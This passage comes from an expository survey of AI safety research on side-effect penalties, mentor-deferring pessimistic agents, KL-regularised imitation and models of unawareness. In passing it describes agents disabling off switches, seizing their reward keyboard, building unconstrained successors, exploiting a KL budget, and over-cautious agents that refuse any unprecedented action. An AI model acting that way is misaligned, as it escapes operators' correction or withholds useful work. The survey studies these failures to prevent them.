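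Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road will crash if the agent stops steering, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) add in *SafeLife 1.0* that such an agent might let go of the wheel as the least disruptive option.

The designer must also decide whether to penalise gains in ability. If an agent is about to be switched off, disabling its off switch greatly increases what it can do, and a penalty on losses alone would allow that. AUP therefore penalises both gains and losses, but Krakovna and colleagues note that this can discourage improvements that people want.

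### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in three small gridworlds. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the fault that the world was built to expose. These are the results for relative reachability with γ at 0.99:

| Penalty | Sushi | Vase on a belt | Box near a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Starting-state baseline | 0 | High | High |
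| Inaction baseline | High | 0 | High |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | High | High | High |

In two of the three worlds, a badly chosen baseline made the agent behave worse than it did with no penalty. However, the inaction baseline worked in the vase world when γ was 1 and the penalty counted only losses, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and therefore is not penalized.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds with randomly generated auxiliary rewards. Their full version behaved as intended in all five. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed in two, disabling an off switch in one and putting a rescued vase back on its belt in the other. A version of AUP that didn't simulate delayed effects also disabled the switch. In a world much like the box example, five random rewards were enough to keep the box out of the corner. But the penalty had to stay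 moderate. Reaching the goal ended the game, after which the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so when λ was above 1 it never finished its task.

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife as a harder test. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds in a marked area and 1 point for each red cell it removes. The reward ignores the fragile green patterns that grow nearby. Wainwright and Eckersley measure side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with those that would have been there if the agent had done nothing. They forbid training penalties that single out green cells, since the agent is supposed to avoid damage without knowing what the test measures.

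Agents without a penalty caused a lot of damage. A simple penalty for each cell that differed from its starting state reduced the damage on static levels, but worked badly on levels with spawners, which keep producing new living cells at random. Some agents destroyed the spawners to keep the board as it had been.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then applied AUP to SafeLife. With billions of possible states, they couldn't assign a random reward to each one. They had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. They compared the result with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

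| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder auxiliary reward, a random weighted sum of what the agent saw, nearly halved side effects in the task with spawners but did little in the others. A large enough λ made the agent stop moving. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked surprisingly poorly compared with one, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. They evaluated the agents on the levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels.

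Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, judged the early results promising for some kinds of side effect but found important problems unsolved. Researchers still build on these designs. The agent in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) imagines several value functions and is penalised for any loss in them, measured from the stepwise inaction baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adopts AUP as a way to encourage cautious, reversible behaviour when the designer's reward may be wrong.

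### Asking which changes are allowed

An agent could also ask a person which side effects are acceptable. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, divides the features of the world into those the agent knows it may change, those it knows it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The agent leaves the uncertain features unchanged unless the person says it may change them. It may ask the person one question about at most k features.

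The agent considers only features that its best plan would change under some possible set of answers. In one example, a robot has to reach a switch, and a carpet, three boxes and two closed doors may be off limits. One box and one door are never worth disturbing, so the robot needn't ask about them. It then chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret:

MR(q) = max [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

Here q is the question, q′ is any other question of the same size, and c is the set of features that the person would allow the agent to change. The term u(q, c) is the value of the best plan the agent could safely follow after asking q. The maximum is over all q′ and c.

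Suppose the robot knows one safe route, worth −10. Crossing the carpet would be worth −4 and moving a box −6, but the robot can ask about only one of them. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits but moving the box would have been fine. The robot then gets −10 when asking about the box would have led to −6, a regret of 4. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the box must stay put but the carpet would have been fine. It then gets −10 when it could have had −4, a regret of 6. The robot therefore asks about the carpet, because that question has the smaller worst-case regret.

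Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm found the question with the smallest maximum regret and took much less time than checking every possibility. Its advantage over a simpler method, which adds features to the question one at a time, was greatest when the robot could ask about 4 of 10 relevant carpets. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a later paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, is about finding a safe plan with as few questions as possible, or proving that none exists.

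This method can protect something that isn't on the list if it depends on something that is. Zhang and colleagues mention a cat that can escape when a robot leaves a door open. The robot has no feature for the cat, but a question about the door may remind the owner of the cat. A question can't bring an unarticulated consideration to mind in this way. A personnel manager in 1970 would probably have given the staffing system permission to move typists between offices.

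### Inferring preferences from a tidy room

Penalties for losing options also discourage changes that people would welcome. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, try to distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones using evidence present before the robot arrives. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking round it to avoid breaking it.

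The robot considers everything a person could have done before it arrived, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that lead to what it now observes:

P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(τ | w)

The weights w describe what the person cares about, s₀ is the state in which the robot starts, and the sum covers every history τ that ends in s₀. Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times and each time had two equally short paths, one of them through the vase. The vase would have survived with probability (½)⁵, or about 3%, if she didn't care about it, and almost certainly if she did. A robot that starts from even odds and finds the vase intact becomes 97% confident that she cares.

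Shah and colleagues' robot behaved as intended in five of six tests, compared with three for the relative reachability agent. In one test, a toy train needed a new battery and Alice had already used one of her two. The robot inferred that she wanted the train to run, and supplied the second battery. The relative reachability agent counted a used-up battery as a side effect to avoid, so it let the train stop.

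The failure involved a vase far from any path Alice would have taken. It would have survived whether she cared or not, so the robot learned nothing about it and broke it. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered paths that passed the vase and inferred that she had avoided breaking it. Shah and colleagues give a more serious example of the same limitation. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so a robot couldn't infer that they want it.

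People often arrange things in ways they can't explain, such as leaving a certain distance between desks, and this method could learn such preferences without anyone describing them. However, Shah and colleagues wrote the features by hand, including one for broken vases, and gave the robot an exact model of its world. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned features and a learned model that simulates people's actions backwards in time. Their agent could reproduce a skill in a physics simulator after seeing a single state. The method still assumes that people chose the current state of the world, including its wrongs. This problem is part of a wider objection to cautious agents.

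### Losses that cost nothing

Turner and colleagues hope that an agent which preserves its options for arbitrary goals will also preserve them for the correct goal, even if nobody knows what that is. The box example shows how this can fail. If we remove the first auxiliary reward from the table, the penalty for pushing the box into the corner drops from 0.33 to 0.01, the same as for the harmless push. The agent still represents the box's position, but no remaining goal requires the box to leave the corner.

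*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) defines a side effect as a loss in the agent's ability to carry out future tasks, so someone has to decide which tasks to include. The paper suggests learning them from human feedback, which again leaves out any loss that people don't recognise.

Relative reachability doesn't need auxiliary rewards, but it depends on how the agent describes the world. If pushing the box scratches the floor but the robot records only positions, the scratch adds no penalty, however large β is. AUP has the same problem because it calculates its Q-values from the same description. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may affect distant parts of the world in ways that its auxiliary values don't reflect, and that they hadn't tested AUP where the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

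Both penalties measure the agent's own abilities, so a loss may go unpenalized even if the agent records it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about AUP and the future-task method, and instead proposes a safety check based on harm to the person in the agent's care. A robot arm that makes people uneasy can still reach every state it could reach before. Under relative reachability, even pain that the robot records incurs no penalty if the pain passes and every state remains within reach.

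The 1970 staffing system could move a typist to a harassing supervisor's office and later move her back, so the assignment itself would incur little or no penalty. Her resignation would add to the penalty, because it would rule out every future in which she still worked there. If the system could predict her resignation, it would have some reason to assign her elsewhere. But if the penalty were measured against the starting state, the system could also reduce it by making it harder for her to resign.

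### Why random goals can still help

In practice, many goals depend on the same things, so an agent that becomes unable to achieve one often becomes unable to achieve others. If a robot breaks a machine in a factory, it can no longer make any of the products that need that machine. Turner and colleagues needed to draw only five random rewards before one happened to protect the box, and they argue that they would have needed an enormous number if goals were unrelated.

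The SafeLife results support this argument. Neither the task reward nor the auxiliary reward included the green patterns, yet the penalty cut the damage to them by more than 60% in two of the four tasks. The experimenters knew they wanted to protect these patterns but didn't tell the agent. But the agent could see the green cells and easily destroy them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these penalties can protect unlabelled considerations, but it doesn't test whether they can protect unrepresented ones.

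Turner and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a reversible change can matter. Suppose an agent can certainly make a change and certainly undo it, and k is the number of steps that the slower of the two takes. For any reward function that gives between 0 and 1 point per step, the change alters the best achievable total by no more than:

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

In the box example, the robot can push the box from cell 2 to cell 3 in 1 step, and then needs 9 steps to return the box and itself to where they started. With γ at 0.99, the push can change the total by at most 8.6 points out of a possible 100. This holds for every reward that depends on the recorded state, including rewards for things nobody has thought of yet. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' agent, a robot that makes only quickly reversible changes gets this protection without anyone having to answer a question.

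The theorem limits what people lose if someone later gives the agent the right goal, but it doesn't make the agent undo anything before then. Turner and colleagues think of reward design as a series of corrections and want the agent to keep later corrections possible. A staffing system that had kept its assignments reversible could have moved typists away from harassing supervisors once women had explained the problem in 1975, but it could not have given Carmita Wood back her health or the years she spent in that laboratory.

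## An agent that assumes the worst and defers to a mentor

Side-effect penalties make an agent careful about the options it might lose. An agent could also refuse to cause anything that has never happened before, and defer to a mentor, either a person or a trusted computer program, when it has no safe alternative. Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They prove that it will probably avoid certain disasters even if its designers never thought of them, but it is a mathematical ideal that would take far too much computation to build.

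### How the agent decides

This agent receives its reward as a number between 0 and 1 at every step, so it doesn't have to infer a reward function from what people do. It is uncertain about the world that produces those numbers. Each of its hypotheses is a world-model, a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward based on everything the agent has done and observed so far. There is no feature list, so a world-model can make the reward depend on any pattern in that history.

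The agent starts with a prior over a large set of world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it then does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models from most to least probable.
2. It works down the ranking until the models it has collected hold more than a share β of the total probability, and ignores the rest.
3. It calculates the value of every possible policy under each collected model. The value is the expected future reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
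4. It chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest.

This applies the worst-case planning of inverse reward design to whole world-models instead of reward weights. The β here is a share of probability, unrelated to the β in reward-inference methods, which measures how closely a person's choices follow her reward.

Suppose a robot carries coffee to another building and can take a corridor, a courtyard or a goods lift. It has three world-models. In model A, all three routes work well. In model B, the lift often gets stuck. In model C, the courtyard's cobbles wreck the robot, and it gets zero reward from then on.

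| World-model | Probability | Corridor | Courtyard | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 27% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 3% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Worst case, β = 0.95 | | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Worst case, β = 0.98 | | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the lift. With β = 0.95, models A and B together hold 97% of the probability, so the pessimistic robot drops model C and takes the courtyard. With β = 0.98, it has to keep model C and takes the corridor.

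An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it needs the mentor to show it what else is possible. It keeps a second posterior, over models of how the mentor chooses actions. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and applies this rule:

defer if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

X is the value of acting as that mentor-model would in that world-model, Y is the worst-case value of the agent's own best policy, and Z is a positive random number. Suppose β is 0.95, the robot is sure that the mentor would take the lift, and Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Y is then 0.7. The robot draws model A 70% of the time. In that case X is 0.9, so the robot defers if Z is below 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, which happens 10% of the time. Under the other two models X is only 0.5, which is less than Y, so the robot doesn't defer. The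 overall chance that it defers is therefore 7%. If Y is 0, every policy might turn out to be worthless, and the agent always defers.

### Three results

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's world-models include the true world and that its mentor-models include the mentor's real way of choosing. They also assume that actual rewards never fall below some small positive number, so the agent never receives a reward of zero, though it considers one possible.

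Under these assumptions, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches that of the mentor's, and may exceed it. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin at every step, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for heads and ½ for tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. The probability of deferring to the mentor also falls towards zero. Neither result includes a bound on how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter explain that in a world where some mistakes are permanent, no agent can have a general limit on how much it loses while learning.

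The third result is about safety and applies to any event that has never happened and that a computer could recognise, within set limits on time and memory, from the agent's history and its next action. As β approaches 1, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will never cause that event unless the mentor has caused it first.

The proof depends on an imaginary world-model:

1. Call the event E. Imagine a world-model that matches the true world exactly until E happens, and predicts zero reward forever afterwards.
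2. As long as E hasn't happened, this doomsday model and the true one make identical predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their probabilities.
3. If β is close enough to 1, the doomsday model is always among those the agent collects.
4. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero.
5. The agent therefore picks an action with a higher worst-case value, or defers to the mentor if there is none.

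The probability that the agent respects the precedent for its whole life is at least:

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model, and c is the probability of the doomsday model divided by that of the true one. Suppose w is 10%, which is very generous, and c is 0.01. With β at 0.99999, the formula guarantees at least 99%. With β at 0.95, as in the coffee example, the result is negative, so it guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period with the mentor in charge could raise w considerably.

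### Why nobody has to define the event

The designers only limit how complicated a world-model may be, and the agent considers every model within that limit. They never write down E. The set of models includes a doomsday model for each event that a computer could recognise within a similar limit, including events nobody has thought of. This makes the theorem unusually relevant to considerations that nobody has articulated.

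It can even help with something the sensors miss. The coffee robot without a microphone can't detect that its motor wakes the baby next door, but its records might show the time and the motor's speed. A computer could then recognise the event "running the motor fast at night", and if that has never happened, the agent probably won't be the first to cause it.

However, the designers have to choose β, and the value they need depends on c, which is different for every event. If the prior favours simple models, c will be small for an event that takes a long program to recognise. The designers can raise β to cover more events, but nobody can calculate c for an event nobody has thought of, so they can't check that they have covered the one that matters.

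The proof also fails if the true world isn't in the set, because the doomsday model is a copy of the true one with a change added. One precaution is to include every world-model that a computer could run, but that makes exact planning hopeless. Cohen and Hutter give an approximate algorithm that considers every possible future up to a certain number of steps ahead. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 1% and the agent may ignore the last 1% of the value, it has to look 459 steps ahead. Even with just two actions, one observation and two possible rewards, there are about 10²⁷⁶ futures to evaluate under each of the agent's collected models.

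### Copying people pessimistically

Developers already use a simpler form of deference when they keep a language model close to its earlier version during training. This earlier version, the base model, predicts what people write. Developers measure the trained model's distance from it by KL divergence, which is roughly the average evidence an observer would gain that the trained model, not the base model, was writing. If the base model behaves in a certain way once in 22,000 conversations, the trained model can do so every time with a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

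*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this may not be enough. A careful imitator is uncertain about what people would do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to many things they would never do, especially simple ones. For example, people might start to pursue exactly the agent's reward after some new event. The paper proves that once an unprecedented event has occurred, some policy earns almost the highest possible reward while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator within a limit. That limit depends on the length of the program needed to describe the event and the agent's goal, and it stays the same however long the agent carries on afterwards. More human data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and it does so extremely slowly.

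In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the language model Mixtral played a student and a trained agent played the teacher. The agent received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, and an empty reply counted as neutral. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent used much of it early to switch to saying nothing, and the student went silent too. A third language model compared transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher 89% of the time, and still did so 85% of the time when the budget was 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would behave like this in even one real conversation in 22,000. They acknowledge that present systems are too weak to show the full failure the theorem describes.

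As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. Suppose one model of a person assigns a 70% probability to her answering a question and 30% to her declining, while another assigns 60% and 40%. The pessimistic imitator answers with probability 60%, declines with probability 30%, and asks for help in the remaining 10% of cases. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it. With high probability, an agent that stays within a given distance of this imitator also stays within that distance of the real person. Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy, because nobody knows how to approximate it efficiently. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a first step, but hesitate to recommend using one where a catastrophe is possible.

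### Estimating the risk of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses pessimism to check actions that another system proposes. Its guardrail uses many theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability that the action will cause harm. The guardrail blocks the action if the highest probability of harm under any theory that is still plausible exceeds a threshold. A theory is plausible if its own probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories.

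For example, suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 27% and 3%, and the risk of harm under them is 1%, 5% and 60% respectively. The weighted average risk is about 4%. With α at 0.1, the guardrail excludes the least probable theory and estimates the risk at 5%. With α at 0.02, it includes that theory and its estimate rises to 60%. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is small enough compared with the prior probability of the true theory, the estimate will probably never be below the true risk.

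Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game with ten levers. Each pull earned the agent a reward, but a reward that was too high caused an explosion that ended the game. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very small α blocked almost everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked very little and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk. The test shows that pessimism can prevent deaths, but it gives little reason to prefer pessimism to a plain average when the theories are this simple. Limiting excessive caution is the first open problem on their list, and they suggest a mentor as one answer.

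The 2020 agent can guard against an event that nobody has specified, whereas this guardrail needs data about harm. Bengio and colleagues consider what happens if the records of harm are unreliable. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. The evidence can't distinguish them as long as every harm is recorded accurately, so a cautious guardrail keeps both. Once the records start to miss harms, the evidence favours the theory about records. The records in the imagined staffing system of 1970 would have missed harms from the start, because the files described a resignation like Carmita Wood's as "personal".

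### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the 2020 agent. The new agent maximises its average expected reward without explicitly considering a worst case. Real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that they could fall as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, it avoids anything new because it could lose far more than it could gain. If its expected value falls to −1 or lower, a mentor takes over.

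With L at 999, a 0.2% chance of getting −L forever is enough to trigger this, because the expected value is then 1 − 1,000 × 0.002 = −1 even if everything else goes perfectly. The agent also occasionally hands control to a randomly chosen mentor to learn from what the mentors do. The chance of starting such a period is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, and they give a rate, which the 2020 paper could not. Their safety theorem also shows how L must grow with the complexity of the event. The agent will not be the first to cause E if:

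L ≥ 2^(K + C)

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise E, and C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the required L, so an event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of more than 10³⁰. The paper's upper limit on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to L, so protection against complicated events may require many calls to the mentor. Considerations that people struggle to put into words may have this problem, because recognising them may also take a long program.

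This agent is not computable either, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They hope developers can adapt existing neural networks to approximate it, and mention that Yinglun Xu and colleagues trained a form of pessimism into neural networks in 2025, for a different purpose. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

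### New does not mean bad

The main objection to these agents is that the proof applies to every unprecedented event, including good ones. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent can't tell good unprecedented events from bad ones, so it will miss good outcomes that its mentors are unable to achieve. In the 1970 staffing case, suppose the usual assignments are worth 0.6 under every plausible world-model. Letting typists refuse a post without giving a reason might be worth 0.8 under the most probable model. But if nobody has tried it, it is worth 0 under a doomsday model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps to the usual assignments.

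The agent then learns nothing that would change its beliefs. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) describes similar "pessimism traps" in people. They get no feedback on the options they pass up, so they have no reason to revise their low opinion of those options.

The agent also has no special reason to avoid harms that are already common, such as sending another typist to a supervisor who harasses women. In Ebtekar and Cohen's version, the protection fades as an event is repeated. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, the agent won't cause it until mentors have done so at least 36 times. This would protect people from a rare abuse, but not from one as common as harassment was in 1970.

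The mentor might not have helped either. The natural choice in 1970 was a personnel manager, who would probably have made the usual assignments. The agent would have learned to match the rewards those assignments earned, and then asked the manager less and less often.

The same objection applies to side-effect penalties, and to inverse reward design when familiar behaviour sets the zero point, because a harm that is already part of the baseline adds no penalty, while reform may add one. Suppose a change would end the harassment but affect none of the features in the agent's reward function. It earns 0 points, minus any penalty for altering the agent's surroundings, so its total can't be above zero, and the agent will never make the change for the sake of the people it would help.

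### What caution still offers

An agent without such caution could make the harm worse, as the robot does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A staffing system designed to reduce resignations might find that women with families to support seldom quit, and send only those women to the supervisors other employees kept leaving. If no employer in its records had ever done this, it would be an unprecedented event that a program could recognise from personnel files. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not do this, even without a concept of harassment.

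Caution also gives people time to work out what is wrong and correct it. Cohen and Hutter prove that an unprecedented event is probably of no use to their agent in pursuing reward, because the agent expects to earn nothing after it. If no agent had ever disabled its operators' controls, this one would have no reason to be the first. They make a similar but informal argument about an agent that can't tell whether its reward reflects its operators' satisfaction or just the number they type into a computer. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent would assume that seizing it would earn only the reward that dissatisfied operators would give. However, the women who worked under the staffing system would have suffered while people found and corrected the problem.

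The mentor can shorten the delay by breaking precedent. If a manager lets typists refuse a post and the agent keeps receiving rewards, this refutes the doomsday model for that event. The agent may then let typists refuse posts itself, but only if its reward is high enough when it does. An agent whose reward is based on typing speed and turnover will keep allowing refusals if they improve those figures, but has no reason to do so for the typists' sake. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors, provided somebody can verify that they are safe.

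A mentor is also responsible only for the last step. In the coin example, an outside observer will eventually become 99% certain that the coin isn't fair, which would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the agent can bring the observer close to 99% and leave the final flip to the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen likewise caution that each mentor inherits the situation that earlier decisions created, so a mentor who would never cause a disaster from a fresh start might cause one after taking over from the agent.

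A well-chosen mentor could help with considerations that nobody can describe. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with β close enough to 1, their agent will probably never take an action that its mentor would never take, as long as a program within the agent's limits can identify such actions. Suppose the mentor were an experienced typist who would never send anyone to a certain supervisor, though she couldn't say why. The agent would also avoid sending anyone to him, even without a feature or a reason. With several mentors, the guarantee covers only actions that all of them avoid, so adding one manager who saw nothing wrong with that supervisor would remove the protection. The guarantee might also offer no protection with a mentor in Connie Korbel's position, who could not remember a job without harassment and so might not have avoided any office.

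## Theories of choice under unforeseen possibilities

The pessimistic agent's hypothesis space is enormous, but the designers fix it at the start and the agent's experience cannot enlarge it. Economists, logicians and philosophers have asked whether a formal agent can allow for a possibility it cannot describe, and what it should believe once somebody describes that possibility.

### A prior with no fixed number of features

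One approach lets the agent decide how many features it needs. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) describes an agent that infers both the reward features and their weights from demonstrations. An expert supplies atomic features, which are yes-or-no facts such as "the cup is above the laptop" or "the cup is upright". The agent combines these with "and" and "not" into composite features, such as "the cup is above the laptop and is not upright". The reward is a weighted sum of the composite features.

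The prior over composites is called the Indian buffet process, after a story about customers at a buffet with infinitely many dishes. Here each customer represents an atomic feature and each dish represents a composite. If a customer takes a dish, that feature is part of that composite.

1. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, α on average.
2. Customer i takes each dish that earlier customers have tried with probability ζ/i, where ζ is the number of customers who took it.
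3. Customer i also tries some new dishes, α/i on average.

The expected number of dishes is α(1 + ½ + … + 1/M) for M customers. With α = 1, four customers try about 2 dishes in total and 31 customers try about 4. The prior therefore favours a short list of features without setting a maximum. The agent searches by proposing small changes, such as adding an atomic feature to a composite, and tends to keep those that help explain the demonstrations better.

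Choi and Kim tested this on a grid of coloured objects. The true reward was 1 near objects of both of two particular colours, −2 near the first colour but not the second, and 0 elsewhere. Their method found four composites, including the two conditions in the true reward. An earlier algorithm from *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), which also combines supplied components, produced 21. In a driving task, the expert drove fast except near police vehicles. Choi and Kim's method again did better than the earlier algorithm, but slightly worse than one that learns a non-linear reward without listing its features.

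Although the prior treats the number of composites as unlimited, M atomic features allow at most 3ᴹ different ones, because each feature can appear in a composite, appear with "not", or be left out. The driving task had 31 atomic features, which allow about 600 trillion composites. None of them can distinguish two situations in which all 31 features are the same. Choi and Kim assume that the expert's set of atomic features includes everything that might affect the reward.

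The method could still have helped the imagined 1970 staffing system. If the system's files recorded each employee's sex and supervisor, the method could have built the feature "a woman who works for this man" and given it a negative weight, although nobody had listed that combination. But it could only have built features from information in the files.

### Why standard models exclude unawareness

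Economists usually represent uncertainty with a list of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains. An agent knows an event if it holds in every state she considers possible. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) argue that such a model cannot represent an agent who is unaware of some events but not others.

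Their example of unawareness is a man who plans a house without foreseeing that city regulations will stop him putting the driveway where he wants it. The economist Oliver Hart had described this happening to him. The man doesn't know that the regulations forbid his driveway, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it. If someone asked him about the regulations, he would realise that he didn't know and would no longer be unaware.

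Some economists had tried to model unforeseen possibilities with agents who fail to draw conclusions from what they observe. Dekel and colleagues adapt a story about Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson. In their version, a dog barks if a person breaks into the house, and a cat howls if another dog gets in.

| What happened | What Watson hears | What Watson considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| A person got in | Barking | A person got in |
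| A dog got in | Howling | A dog got in |
| Nobody got in | Nothing | All three |

Holmes concludes from the silence that nobody got in, but Watson does not. When nobody has got in, Watson doesn't know that a person got in. He also doesn't know that he lacks this knowledge, because he can't rule out the first row, where he would have it. This looks like unawareness of a human intruder.

However, the model also implies that Watson is aware of his own unawareness of a human intruder. He is unaware of a human intruder only in the third row, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the same event as "nobody got in". Watson never knows that nobody got in, but in every row he knows that he doesn't know it, so he is aware of that event.

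Dekel and colleagues propose three axioms to rule this out:

- **Plausibility:** if an agent is unaware of an event, she doesn't know it and doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- **KU introspection:** she never knows that she is unaware of a particular event.
- **AU introspection:** if she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models usually add necessitation, the assumption that an agent always knows whatever is true in every state, such as "it is raining or it isn't". The theorem is that an agent who satisfies all four assumptions is never unaware of anything:

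1. Suppose she is unaware of an event E in some state.
2. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of being unaware of E.
3. By plausibility, she doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of E.
4. By KU introspection, "she doesn't know that she is unaware of E" is true in every state.
5. By necessitation, she must know anything that is true in every state, which contradicts step 3.

In symbols, K(E) is the set of states where she knows E, U(E) is the set where she is unaware of it, Ω is the set of all states, and ¬ means "every state except these":

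U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Giving up necessitation doesn't help much. If the agent still knows everything that follows from each thing she knows, then being unaware of even one event means she knows nothing. A model can avoid both results by dropping that assumption too. But Dekel and colleagues argue that someone who is aware of rain must at least know that if it is raining, it is raining. If this modest requirement is added to the three axioms, the agent is either aware of everything or unaware of everything.

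They trace the problem to two assumptions in standard models, that every state completely describes a real possibility and that whether an agent knows a statement depends only on the states in which it is true. They sketch a model that drops the first assumption by adding subjective states, which describe the world as the agent sees it. The man's subjective state leaves out driveway regulations, so a statement about them is neither true nor false there, though an observer can correctly say that he doesn't know about them. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) develops a model for several people, with separate state spaces for poorer and richer vocabularies.

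Others question how much the theorem rules out. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that the standard model can represent unawareness if necessitation is revised. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and defends standard models for two of them. How much the theorem rules out therefore depends on what we mean by unawareness, but the axioms fit the man with the driveway well.

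They also fit reward inference. An agent that updates over a fixed hypothesis space assigns that space probability one, whatever it observes. This is the probabilistic counterpart of necessitation. The agent cannot describe its ignorance of a missing feature using only its own hypotheses, though a designer who knows about the feature can.

### Preferring a larger menu

People can prepare for changes they can't describe by keeping their options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people rank menus, or sets of options from which they will choose later. A person who is certain of her future tastes values a menu as much as its best item. Someone less certain may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone.

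Suppose a typist is comparing two posts, a and b. Her later opinion of them depends on which of two subjective states turns out to be the right one:

| Menu | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| {b} | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| {a, b} | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Each figure is the value of the best post on the menu in that state, so the value of a menu A is:

V(A) = Σₛ max u(x, s)

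The sum is over the subjective states s, the maximum is over the posts x in A, and u(x, s) is the value of post x in state s. The right to choose later is worth 2 points more than being assigned to either post now.

Kreps's theorem works back from a person's ranking of menus to subjective states, so the typist never has to explain what might change her mind. If adding options never makes a menu worse, and options that add nothing to a menu still add nothing after it gains others, then some list of subjective states reproduces her ranking through this formula.

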